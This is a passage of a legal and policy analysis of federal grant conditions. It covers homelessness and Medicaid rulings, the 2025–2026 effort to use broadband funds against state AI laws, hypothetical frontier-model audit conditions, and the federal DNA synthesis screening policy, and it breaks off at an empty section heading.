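The first condition required recipients to certify that none of their programmes violated federal antidiscrimination law. The civil rights statute it relied on covers only programmes that receive federal money, so the court let the government require the certification for those programmes but not for anything else a city does. The dissenting judge agreed with this part of the ruling.

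Another condition made recipients agree in advance that obeying antidiscrimination law was "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The False Claims Act imposes triple damages on people who defraud the government, but the government must show that the violation was material, and a signed admission would make that easier. The majority held that neither the civil rights statute nor the False Claims Act let an agency settle materiality by contract.

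HUD also barred recipients from using homelessness grants to promote "gender ideology", elective abortion or illegal immigration. It relied on a clause that lets it set other terms for running the programme in "an effective and efficient manner". The majority read the clause as covering the work of housing people. It gave the example of a case manager who uses a transgender client's chosen name while finding the client a shelter bed. The statute doesn't forbid this, but it might breach HUD's condition and cost the city its grant. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented because he thought the executive branch had acted within its authority to set terms for its own grants.

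An earlier dispute depended on the meaning of one phrase. In 2017 and 2018 the Justice Department required states and cities that wanted police grants to certify that they obeyed a federal law against restricting the exchange of immigration information with federal officials. The grant statute required applicants to certify that they would follow "all other applicable Federal laws". Three appeals courts read this as laws that apply to the grant and ruled against the department. The Second Circuit read it as including any law that applies to the applicant and ruled for the department. The Supreme Court never resolved the split, because in 2021 the department dropped the conditions and the parties dropped the case.

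Congress later wrote the condition into statute for some of that money. Its 2025 budget law provided new police grants and said that only governments complying with the information-sharing law could receive them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The constitutional limits still apply.

Agencies can write valid funding conditions if Congress gives them authority over the subject. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) the Supreme Court let the health secretary require staff at facilities funded by Medicare and Medicaid to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Congress had told the secretary to set the requirements he found necessary for patients' health and safety. A vaccination rule fits that wording much better than a rule about gender ideology fits "effective and efficient". An agency that wanted to require safety tests of AI systems bought with grant money would need similar wording about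 safety, or would have to show that testing helps the funded programme achieve its purpose.

Recipients who defeat an unlawful condition in court may need a second lawsuit to get their money. In two interim orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that demands for payment under cancelled grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote decided the second case, thought that challenges to the policy behind the cancellations could probably stay in the ordinary federal courts. A city that has already spent millions expecting a grant could decide that accepting the condition would cost less than suing.

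### Who can enforce a condition

Recipients of federal funds brought the lawsuits over Medicaid and transport to resist a condition, but the plaintiffs in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025) wanted to enforce one. Federal law requires state Medicaid programmes to let patients use any qualified provider willing to treat them. In July 2018 South Carolina's governor barred clinics that perform abortions from the state's programme, even for other kinds of care. Planned Parenthood and a patient, Julie Edwards, then sued, according to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court says beneficiaries have no Section 1983 private right of action*.

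The challengers relied on Section 1983, an 1871 law that lets people sue state officials who violate their federal rights. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that they could not use it to enforce Medicaid's provider-choice condition, as the Congressional Research Service's *High Court Rejects Private Challenges to Medicaid Provider Requirements* (2025) explains. The justices held that a statute may benefit patients without giving each patient a right to enforce it, and that Congress must be unmistakably clear if it wants to create such a right. They did not decide whether South Carolina had broken the condition.

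Whether a person can sue depends heavily on how Congress worded the condition. A student-privacy law says that "no funds shall be made available" to schools that release records without consent. In 2002 the Court held that a student whose records a university had released could not sue, because the law addresses the official who distributes the money. The nursing home law refers to the rights of each resident, including freedom from unnecessary restraints, and in 2023 the Court let residents sue under it. In *Medina* the justices treated that 2023 ruling as the only reliable model.

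The Court is just as strict about what a successful plaintiff can recover. It has refused damages for emotional distress against a physical therapy provider, and damages against Texas for violating a prisoner's religious rights, because the statutes did not clearly warn recipients of that liability. Since *Landor*, plaintiffs usually cannot recover damages from a recipient's employees either.

When nobody else can sue, enforcement falls to the funding agency, which can demand a correction, recover money or stop paying. These remedies are a poor substitute for a lawsuit by the patient in South Carolina. If federal officials withheld the state's Medicaid money, she still couldn't see her chosen provider and might lose her other care as well. Officials know this, so they are reluctant to withhold money. The speed limit had a similar problem when Congress repeatedly stepped in to stop penalties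 it had written into law.

The False Claims Act fills part of the gap. When a recipient knowingly lies to get federal money, the Act lets private people, often employees, sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. These suits can be brought against companies and cities but not states, and they compensate the Treasury for the fraud, not the person harmed by the broken promise. For people injured by an untested AI system to sue over a testing condition, Congress would have to give them that right in the statute and specify whom they could sue and for what.

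Of the conditions on states in the table, only the Medicaid expansion failed because of the amount of money at stake.

| Condition | Money at stake | Who wrote it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age of 21 | Under 0.5% of South Dakota's budget | Congress | Supreme Court upheld it in 1987 |
| 55 mph speed limit | About 95% of Nevada's highway funds; the court did not calculate a share of the state budget | Congress | Ninth Circuit upheld it in 1989 |
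| Medicaid expansion | Over 10% of a typical state's budget | Congress | Supreme Court removed the threat to existing funds in 2012; 40 states and the District of Columbia have joined |
| Immigration information, police grants | Too small a share of budgets for the plaintiffs to claim coercion | Justice Department | Three appeals courts ruled against it and one for it; the department dropped it in 2021 |
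| Immigration enforcement, transport grants | Billions of dollars across 20 states | Department of Transportation | Rhode Island court struck it down in 2025; the government dropped its appeal in 2026 |

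## Broadband money and state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025 a judge in Rhode Island struck down the immigration condition on transport grants, partly because no statute authorised it. Five weeks later President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to attach an AI condition to broadband grants, under a law that never mentions AI. States would lose money if the administration considered their AI laws too burdensome. By early December 2026 the department had apparently not applied the condition to any state. Even so, Virginia's legislators had put off most of their AI bills, partly to protect their grant.

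### How the broadband programme divides its money

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) in 2021, with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, runs it.

Congress set each state's share by a formula, as McGrail explains in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (2026). The formula is based on the state's share of the country's locations without broadband, with more money for places that are expensive to reach. Before that extra money is counted, a state with 2 percent of those locations would get about 2 percent of the total, or roughly $850 million.

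To draw on its share, a state sends NTIA an initial proposal and then a final one. The agency must decide whether "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest, serves the purposes of the act and fits one of six categories. Five cover building networks, connecting community institutions, mapping and planning, wiring apartment buildings, and helping people get online. The sixth is any use the agency finds necessary "to facilitate the goals of the Program". If a state fails to use its money, NTIA must redistribute it by the same formula.

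NTIA announced each state's allocation in June 2023. Two years later, under the Trump administration, it made states choose builders again under rules that let satellite and fixed wireless companies compete with fibre. It also withdrew approval for other uses, such as digital literacy classes. The cheaper network-building awards left about $21 billion unspent, half of the programme. This money is called the "non-deployment" funds.

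### The Senate's offer of June 2025

The ten-year ban on state AI rules in the 2025 budget bill was originally a direct preemption of state law. In June 2025 senators rewrote it as a condition on broadband money, and the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, let it proceed. The new version added $500 million to the BEAD broadband program for states that agreed not to enforce laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems".

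Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said the condition would apply only to the $500 million. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it would apply to all $42.45 billion. NTIA had committed the earlier money to the states, but the states had not yet committed any of it to the companies that would build the networks. On her reading, they could not do so until they certified that they would not enforce AI laws.

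Her example was Utah, which had $317 million in broadband money and a law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. Utah would have had to certify even if it wanted none of the new funds. If it refused, NTIA could take back the $317 million and give it to states that had certified.

In *The AI Moratorium*, written for the legal research group LawAI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) took a position between those of the two senators. They read the main condition as covering only money committed after the bill became law, which supported Cruz. But a separate clause let the Commerce Department withdraw grants from any state that broke the moratorium, and it did not distinguish old money from new. A state that accepted any of the $500 million and then broke the moratorium, perhaps by accident, could lose all its broadband grants.

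A state that refused the new money was safer, but if the department withdrew the state's grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the moratorium to get the money back. Bullock (2025) later wrote in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the final drafts threatened the older money only in states that accepted some of the new money.

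That made it a poor offer. An equal split of the $500 million among the programme's 56 states and territories would give each about $9 million, while the average existing grant was about $758 million, so a state would have risked about $85 of existing funding for each new dollar. A state that wanted to keep its AI laws could decline the money, much as states could decline the Medicaid expansion after 2012.

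States that accepted the money might also have faced lawsuits from AI companies. The draft said no participating state "may enforce" the covered laws, and it did not leave enforcement of this ban to the Commerce Department alone. Courts had let private parties sue under similar wording in a 1978 airline law, so Bullock and Arnold thought companies could probably sue to block a state AI law. By contrast, the Medicaid patient in South Carolina could not sue to enforce a condition written to benefit her.

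The Senate struck the provision almost unanimously. By November 2025 Republicans in Congress were looking for another way to pass a ban, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump acted without Congress the following month. A president cannot override state law by executive order, and this one did not claim to. It gave instructions to federal agencies, several of them aimed at state AI laws:

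- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over AI laws it considered unlawful.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026.
- By the same date it would issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible for non-deployment funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".
- Every agency would check whether it could withhold its own discretionary grants from those states.

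Bullock thought the funding provisions had the most potential to change what states did. Discretionary grants are potentially a far larger threat than BEAD, since the federal government gives states and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. But Congress created those grants for other purposes, and he expected agencies to be unable to withhold most of them.

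The order put more money at risk than the Senate's final drafts had. Those drafts let a state protect its existing grant by turning down the new money, but under the order a state could lose its share of the $21 billion for keeping an AI law that the Commerce Department objected to.

States also had to guess which laws the department would object to. The order criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name. A leaked draft also criticised California's law on the largest AI models, but the final version did not. Bullock still thought the administration would probably target such laws. The order told White House officials to exempt child safety laws when drafting a bill for Congress, but that exemption did not cover the lawsuits or the broadband money.

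### Whether the broadband law allows the condition

The administration had not yet defended its theory in court when McGrail reconstructed it in January 2026. The theory relied on NTIA's duty to decide whether a proposed use of funds is in the public interest and serves the act's purposes. The order asserted that a patchwork of state AI laws would hold back applications that need fast networks, and so undermine the networks the programme was paying for. If that is right, NTIA could consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to approve the state's spending.

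McGrail, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, thinks the states have the better argument. The statute tells NTIA to judge "the use of funds proposed", which refers to the spending plan. Whether a state regulates chatbots doesn't affect the merits of its plan to buy laptops for libraries. The catch-all category covers uses necessary for the programme's goals. Courts usually read such a clause in light of the items listed before it, which here all concern connections.

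The funding formula is another difficulty for the administration. Congress used it to set each state's share and required NTIA to redistribute unused money in the same way. If the agency could deny a state its share because of an unrelated law, it could override the formula whenever it liked.

The administration's theory also has no obvious limit. McGrail points out that NTIA could as easily withhold money from states that restrict cryptocurrency, because blockchain applications use fast networks too. Bullock found the claimed link between AI laws and broadband hard to take seriously because he could not see how a transparency rule for AI companies would affect an internet provider's ability to build a network.

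Even if a court found the statute ambiguous, McGrail expects the states to win. Under the major questions doctrine, agencies need clear permission from Congress before they claim power over matters of great economic and political importance. Courts also require Congress to speak clearly when it attaches conditions to state grants or displaces state authority. The broadband law never mentions AI, so it lacks the clear language these rules require.

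McGrail's group works on AI safety, so he is not a neutral observer, and he had worked for a deputy commerce secretary. But his method is close to the one the Ninth Circuit used seven months later in ruling against the conditions on homelessness grants. Bullock, writing before that ruling, said only that the states had at least a decent chance.

### Why the states might still lose in court

The broadband law makes NTIA's decisions unusually hard to challenge. It exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, which was one of the three grounds on which the states won the transport case. It also sends every challenge to the federal trial court in Washington, DC, which must uphold a decision unless it resulted from corruption, fraud or similar misconduct, so a state could lose even if it showed that NTIA had misread the statute.

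The states have two ways around the limits on review. They could argue that a decision outside NTIA's authority is not a decision "under" the statute, so the limits do not apply. The Supreme Court recognises such claims but has recently described them as narrow. They could also argue that the condition is unconstitutional, since courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

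McGrail thought the condition would probably pass at least three of the five tests from the drinking-age case, including the coercion test. The clear-notice test depends on whether the statute lets NTIA impose an AI condition, and the relatedness test probably does too. If the limits on judicial review keep a court from deciding that question directly, the states could still raise it as a constitutional claim about notice.

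On coercion the numbers favour the administration.

| Condition | Share of the state's budget at risk | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking age, South Dakota | Under 0.5% | Every year |
| AI laws, West Virginia | About 2.8% | Once |
| Medicaid expansion, typical state | Over 10% | Every year |

West Virginia is among the most exposed states. Its estimated share of the non-deployment funds is roughly $570 million, or about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget. Spread over five years, the loss of this one-time payment would be about 0.6 percent of the budget a year.

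A state may give in even if it would eventually win. Bullock warned that the prospect of losing the money, or waiting years for it, could discourage some states from passing AI laws at all.

### The list that did not appear

The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026. It was the only agency to meet the order's deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group.

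The Commerce Department almost certainly did not publish its list of state AI laws by the March 11 deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported on April 24 that the department had not completed or announced either the list or the broadband rules. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, also records the missed deadline. Later reporting gives no sign that the list has come out since. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* states that the department published the list on March 11 and that it named Colorado's law and California's law on the largest models, but the page seems to give the due date as the publication date.

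In mid-June the White House had still given no indication that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld any money, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

The delay affected every state, including those with no significant AI laws. In June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance on the unspent money would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). On September 3 the agency invited states to propose new network-building projects for locations that earlier rounds had missed. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that the agency did not specify how much of the roughly $21 billion these projects would use, and left other uses to "subsequent guidance". The next day NTIA confirmed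 that this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

By the end of September, senators from both parties were pressing for the non-deployment funds. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) lists Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana among the signers of a letter to the department. Withholding the money would hurt rural states that the president's party represents. Congress blocked the speed limit's penalties when too many states faced them, and the administration may hesitate for similar reasons.

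### Virginia shelves its bills

The threat had its clearest effect before any agency acted on it. Most of the AI bills that Virginia's legislators proposed for 2026 died or were postponed to 2027, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House of Delegates' technology committee, required that bills not conflict with the state's consumer data law or Trump's order, or add significantly to the state's costs. Bills on children's use of chatbots, AI in therapy and insurers' use of AI stalled in the House. Hayes turned his own bill, which would have created a class of certified AI providers, into a study.

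In February Hayes told the committee that more than $800 million was at stake (Cardinal News, *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly*, 2026). By May he cited $1.48 billion (WHRO, 2026). The larger figure is Virginia's whole BEAD allocation, but the order threatened only the non-deployment part, so the lower figure is closer to what the state risked losing.

A vague threat can deter more legislation than a precise one, as one of the stalled bills shows. Michelle Lopes Maldonado thought her bill to protect children from harmful chatbots was safe because the order seemed to exempt child safety. Then the White House warned Republican-led Utah about a bill that also dealt with child safety. The House committee postponed Maldonado's bill until 2027.

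Hayes had reasons besides the order. He thought many of the bills were premature and badly built, and he saw little advantage in Virginia going first. Saddam Salim, the senator behind the insurance bill, called the order a "smoke screen" for legislators who were moving too slowly. He doubted the bills would have cost the state its money, and thought the attorney general could have sued if they had. Because the committee applied all its requirements at once, nobody can tell how many bills would have passed without the order.

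New Mexico reacted more calmly. It was due $675 million, and $293 million of that, or 43 percent, had still not been released in June, Davis reported in *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding* (2026). Jeff Lopez, the head of the state's broadband office, told legislators that his staff had reviewed New Mexico's laws and found none that could conflict with the order. There was no federal list to check against, so the review was only the state's own guess. The broadband office had also advised on AI bills during the last session and offered to do so again.

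Conditions like this one are easier to satisfy than the speed limit was. A state that agrees not to regulate AI only has to leave a bill in committee. It needs no police or inspectors, and AI companies are happy to go unregulated. Once the state complies, the funder has what it wanted, because there is no rule for people to ignore.

### States that legislated anyway

Nationwide, the order slowed state legislation only a little, if at all. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although the legislatures of ten states without a new law were still in session.

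If broadband money had driven the decline, states with larger grants should have been less likely to pass laws. The 29 states with new laws had an average allocation of $742 million, and the 21 without had an average of $921 million. This is weak support for the idea, and one large state can shift the averages. Counting California, which was widely expected to pass an AI law later in the year, among the states with laws narrows the gap to about $780 million against $874 million. (Brennen prints these two figures in the opposite order, but only this order agrees with his earlier averages.) He saw no simple pattern in which states passed laws, either by grant size or by the party in power.

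Dollar totals are also a poor measure of the pressure on a state, because Texas can lose a large grant more easily than West Virginia can lose a smaller one. Comparing each state's grant with its budget would be a better measure.

The order may have had more influence on what states regulated. They passed 28 laws on data centres and 14 on companion chatbots, eight of the latter in states where Republicans control the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. The order had told officials drafting the federal bill to leave child safety and data centres to the states. But both subjects were already popular, so states might well have chosen them anyway. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared, and Colorado cut back the one the order had criticised. Bullock had described that law as unpopular even with the governor who signed it, so Colorado's change may also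 have had little to do with broadband money.

Some legislators dismissed the threat. Illinois passed a bill on the largest AI developers with almost unanimous support, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that the state was "pretty independent". By October, California, New York and Illinois all had such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In December, a technology industry association reported that state regulation of AI was still expanding, with interest from both parties (Jones, in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, 2026).

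### California takes the money and disputes the terms

California had passed more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), so it had the most to lose from Trump's executive order. On November 3, 2026, it accepted $1.4 billion in broadband money. Consumer advocates had urged it to refuse because they were worried about telecommunications rules, not AI. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that they feared the grant terms would in effect cancel the state's net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic. California also wanted to keep its rule that certain phone companies must serve anyone who asks.

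The state's utilities commission took the money and sent the Commerce Department a letter calling the terms vague and maintaining that they did not override state law. Neenan reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026) that the administration gave the letter little weight. The two sides signed the same agreement but disagree about what it requires, and a court may have to settle the dispute if the department tries to enforce the terms.

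California got this money without giving up its AI laws, but it was deployment money, which the order on AI did not threaten. This does not show what would happen if the state asked for its share of the non-deployment funds.

### Direct preemption as the alternative

Congress could override state AI laws without using grants. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The bill would cover state laws on AI development (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)) and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026)).

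Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and leading members of both parties criticized it, according to the Associated Press. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

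Preemption would avoid most of the difficulties with the broadband condition. It would apply in every state at once, whether or not a state could afford to refuse the money, and courts would not have to decide whether AI is related to broadband. But it needs a majority in both chambers of Congress. The 2025 moratorium could not get one, and the order was an attempt to do without one.

In November 2026 Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. The law firm WilmerHale, in its advice to clients *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects much more AI legislation at both the state and federal levels. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

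### The condition in reverse

The same money could in theory push states towards regulation. Suppose the government offered the $21 billion only to states that require developers of the most powerful AI models, often called frontier models, to hire an independent auditor each year to check their safety practices. Whether this condition would pass the tests from the drinking-age and Medicaid cases depends heavily on who writes it.

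| Test | NTIA writes it under the present law | Congress writes it into a new law |
|---|---|---|
| General welfare | Passes | Passes |
| Clear notice | Probably fails, because the law never mentions AI | Passes if the law defines the developers, the audit and the deadline |
| Relatedness | Doubtful | Probably passes, because the test is lenient |
| No other constitutional bar | Probably passes | Probably passes |
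| Coercion | Passes | Passes if only unspent money is at risk |

An agency that wrote this condition on its own would face the arguments McGrail made against Trump's order. If "the public interest" in a broadband law does not let NTIA punish states for regulating AI, it also does not let NTIA punish them for failing to regulate it. The limits on court review would protect both conditions equally, so people who want AI regulation have a reason not to rely on those limits.

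If Congress wrote the condition, relatedness would be the weakest point. Congress could argue that auditing powerful models protects the networks the grants pay for, because those models can help attackers break in. That link is less direct than the one between the drinking age and highway safety. The test is lenient, but a judge could still find the link too weak, as the Rhode Island judge did with immigration and transport. Congress would be safer attaching audits to money for AI research or cybersecurity.

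An audit requirement probably would not make states violate anyone's constitutional rights, but a rule forcing developers to publish their auditors' opinions could prompt free speech claims. Developers might also argue that different audits in different states burden interstate commerce. Bullock thinks such claims would probably fail against the existing state laws on frontier models, and they would be weaker still if Congress had asked for the audits.

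Whether the condition is coercive depends on which money Congress puts at risk. The unspent funds are at most about 3 percent of any state's budget. Including the network-building grants would roughly double the amount, to perhaps 6 percent in West Virginia, which is in the range the Supreme Court left undecided. Including them would also threaten money that states had accepted for another purpose, which is what troubled the Court about Medicaid.

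A well-drafted condition would therefore probably be lawful, but it would put the least pressure on the states that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Brennen's averages imply that California's full allocation is about $1.86 billion, so roughly $460 million remains after the $1.4 billion it has accepted. That is about 0.15 percent of the state's annual budget of more than $300 billion. West Virginia, which has no frontier developer to audit, has nearly twenty times as much at stake relative to its budget.

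During the debate over the 2025 moratorium, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry made the same point about the opposite condition. They wrote that small conservative states with large rural populations needed the money, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass". California might well adopt audits without any payment, since it already regulates frontier developers. But if it decided against them, $460 million would be unlikely to change that decision.

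A state can write its law to cover any developer that offers a model to its residents, so in principle West Virginia could require an audit of a company in San Francisco. It would then need people who could judge the audit's quality, and the will to fight a company that ignored the law. A legislature that only wanted the broadband money could pass the audit requirement and hire nobody to read the results. Nevada did much the same when it kept its highway money by setting a $5 fine for speeding.

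Refusing the money would also hurt a state's residents who are waiting for broadband, while frontier AI developers would lose nothing. The June 2026 House draft would put the duty directly on four named companies, so its audits would not depend on how badly any state needed the money.

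## Research grants and the screening of DNA orders

Research grants are tied more closely than broadband grants to the conduct the government wants to change, because the university that receives a grant also buys the laboratory supplies. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on this connection. Under the resulting rule, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check what they are selling and to whom. The rule was due to start in April 2025, but President Trump ordered a replacement nine days after that date, and the new version does not take full effect until October 2027.

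### Why an AI order dealt with DNA

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends as text. Most of it goes into ordinary research, but in 2002 scientists in New York showed that they could make working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Biden's executive order addressed the risk that AI would help people design something harmful. A design does no damage until somebody makes it, so Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, treat the DNA order as the main point for stopping misuse.

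The idea of using grants to promote screening was already 17 years old. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace it to December 2006, when a federal advisory board recommended that the government make research money conditional on buying DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Officials instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010, because they could update it more easily than a law and would not need staff to enforce it.

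### What the 2024 framework required

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the first version on April 29, 2024. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) gave funding agencies 180 days to impose the condition, which would have meant late October, and expected other research funders to adopt it too. The final version, published in September, set the start at April 26, 2025. A supplier had to:

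- declare, on its website or on request, that it followed the framework;
- check orders for "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous organisms or toxins;
- verify that customers who wanted such sequences, or machines that make DNA in the laboratory, had a legitimate use for them;
- report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least three years;
- protect its data and computer systems.

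The researcher only had to choose a supplier that did these things. Some universities would have been suppliers as well as buyers, because a campus facility that makes DNA for others as a service counted as a supplier, according to a guide from Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security (2025). A second stage, planned for October 13, 2026, would have made the screening itself stricter (*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*).

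The rule was weakest on verification, because suppliers vouched for themselves, much as states in the early years of the speed limit only had to certify that they were enforcing it. Biden had ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write technical specifications, and the Department of Homeland Security to design tests. Neither agency had done so when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A university could therefore have obeyed the rule and still bought from a supplier whose screening did not work.

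### Eighteen months without a clear rule

The rescission left the framework's standing in doubt but did not formally withdraw it. On May 5, 2025, Trump signed a new order on the safety of biological research. According to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework, make the screening verifiable and add ways to enforce it. It also gave OSTP 180 days to produce a strategy for dangerous research done without federal money.

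The health department's page on the rule, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said that a revision or replacement was coming. The August deadline passed without one. On June 24, 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP to ask whether a new framework existed. Universities that wanted to comply had a framework that the government had promised to revise or replace, and no date for the new version.

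OSTP's delay resembles the Commerce Department's failure to publish its list of state AI laws, but the effects were different. Virginia's legislators held back bills because of a threat that nobody had carried out. A university that delayed changing its suppliers in 2025 ran little risk, because the government had already said that the old rule would end.

### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. It applies to recipients of federal life sciences money and to anyone they pass it on to. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes a much firmer rule than the old one.

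Suppliers must screen orders with software that NIST has verified, and NIST will test the software and the suppliers. Suppliers must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that make DNA may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers.

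The supplier list may improve compliance more than the penalties will. Compliance with the speed limit depended on millions of drivers, each deciding alone on every trip. A university can program its purchasing system to reject suppliers not on the list, so a researcher would have to go out of their way to break the rule.

The penalties give universities a reason to police their researchers. A violation can bring an immediate loss of funding and up to five years without eligibility for more, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Since *Landor*, policing individual researchers has been mainly the university's job.

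The policy also ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act. This part may be vulnerable, because the Ninth Circuit blocked a clause on materiality in August, and a similar clause here would face the same objection. Whistleblowers also can't sue many public universities under the Act, because those universities count as part of their state.

The buying rule has a better chance in court than the immigration condition on transport grants had. It concerns what recipients buy for research, so it might satisfy even Justice O'Connor's narrow view that a condition should govern how the recipient spends the money. But it is still executive policy, which a later president can revise, and NIST's work depends on funding from Congress. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked Congress to write the funding requirement into law in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene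 Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025).

### Buyers outside the grants

Someone who buys DNA with private money has no grant to lose. The 2024 framework did not cover such buyers, and neither does the new policy. The new policy encourages screening of all orders, but according to NTI it provides no way to achieve this.

No official figures exist for how much of the market the condition covers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. Mehta and Hopkins cite the same fraction for life sciences research as a whole, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives it for research on human pathogens. None of these estimates measures the share of sales. Drug companies are among the largest buyers of DNA, so federal money could pay for well under three-quarters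 of orders.

American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases. If three-quarters of those purchases were federally funded, the condition would directly cover 22 to 30 percent of the world total.

The grant condition could indirectly reach more orders, because a supplier may find it simplest to screen everybody. Suppose a supplier earns $10 on an average order and screening costs $1. If three-quarters of its sales go to federally funded buyers, refusing to screen saves $1 per order but loses an average of $7.50. Screening every order would still pay if those buyers made up only 15 percent of sales. Mehta and Hopkins expect foreign suppliers to make the same choice to keep their American customers, and think US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. That estimate seems to assume a rule for the whole American market, whereas the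 grant condition covers only federally funded buyers.

A supplier with no federally funded customers has the opposite incentive. Screening earns it nothing, and without screening it can charge $1 less than its competitors. The cost of screening also matters more every year, because DNA keeps getting cheaper while the experts who review flagged orders stay expensive.

A high average compliance rate can also mislead when the rule is DNA screening. If 90 percent of drivers slow down, the roads are safer in rough proportion. DNA screening exists to stop a very small number of people, who are unlikely to hold a federal grant and have good reason to look for a supplier that does not check, so a rule could cover nearly all honest buyers and still miss most of the people it is meant to stop. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who work for the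 biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want policies that leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers would let an order through. They warn that, without further fixes, many current screening methods may already be inadequate because of AI agents.

Only a direct mandate would cover every supplier. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House has a bipartisan counterpart, H.R. 10197. Neither had passed by mid-November, and NTI was already urging lawmakers to merge them and enact the combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and have to be reintroduced.

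States have mostly copied the federal method. A 2022 California law requires the California State University system to write purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards, and asks the University of California to do the same. Maryland considered licensing suppliers directly, with fines of up to $1,000 a day, but the sponsors withdrew the bill in 2021, after the state's technology council argued that the matter needed federal regulation. The European Union is considering a mandate for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA there, with penalties of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue.

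### A rule that scientists helped to write

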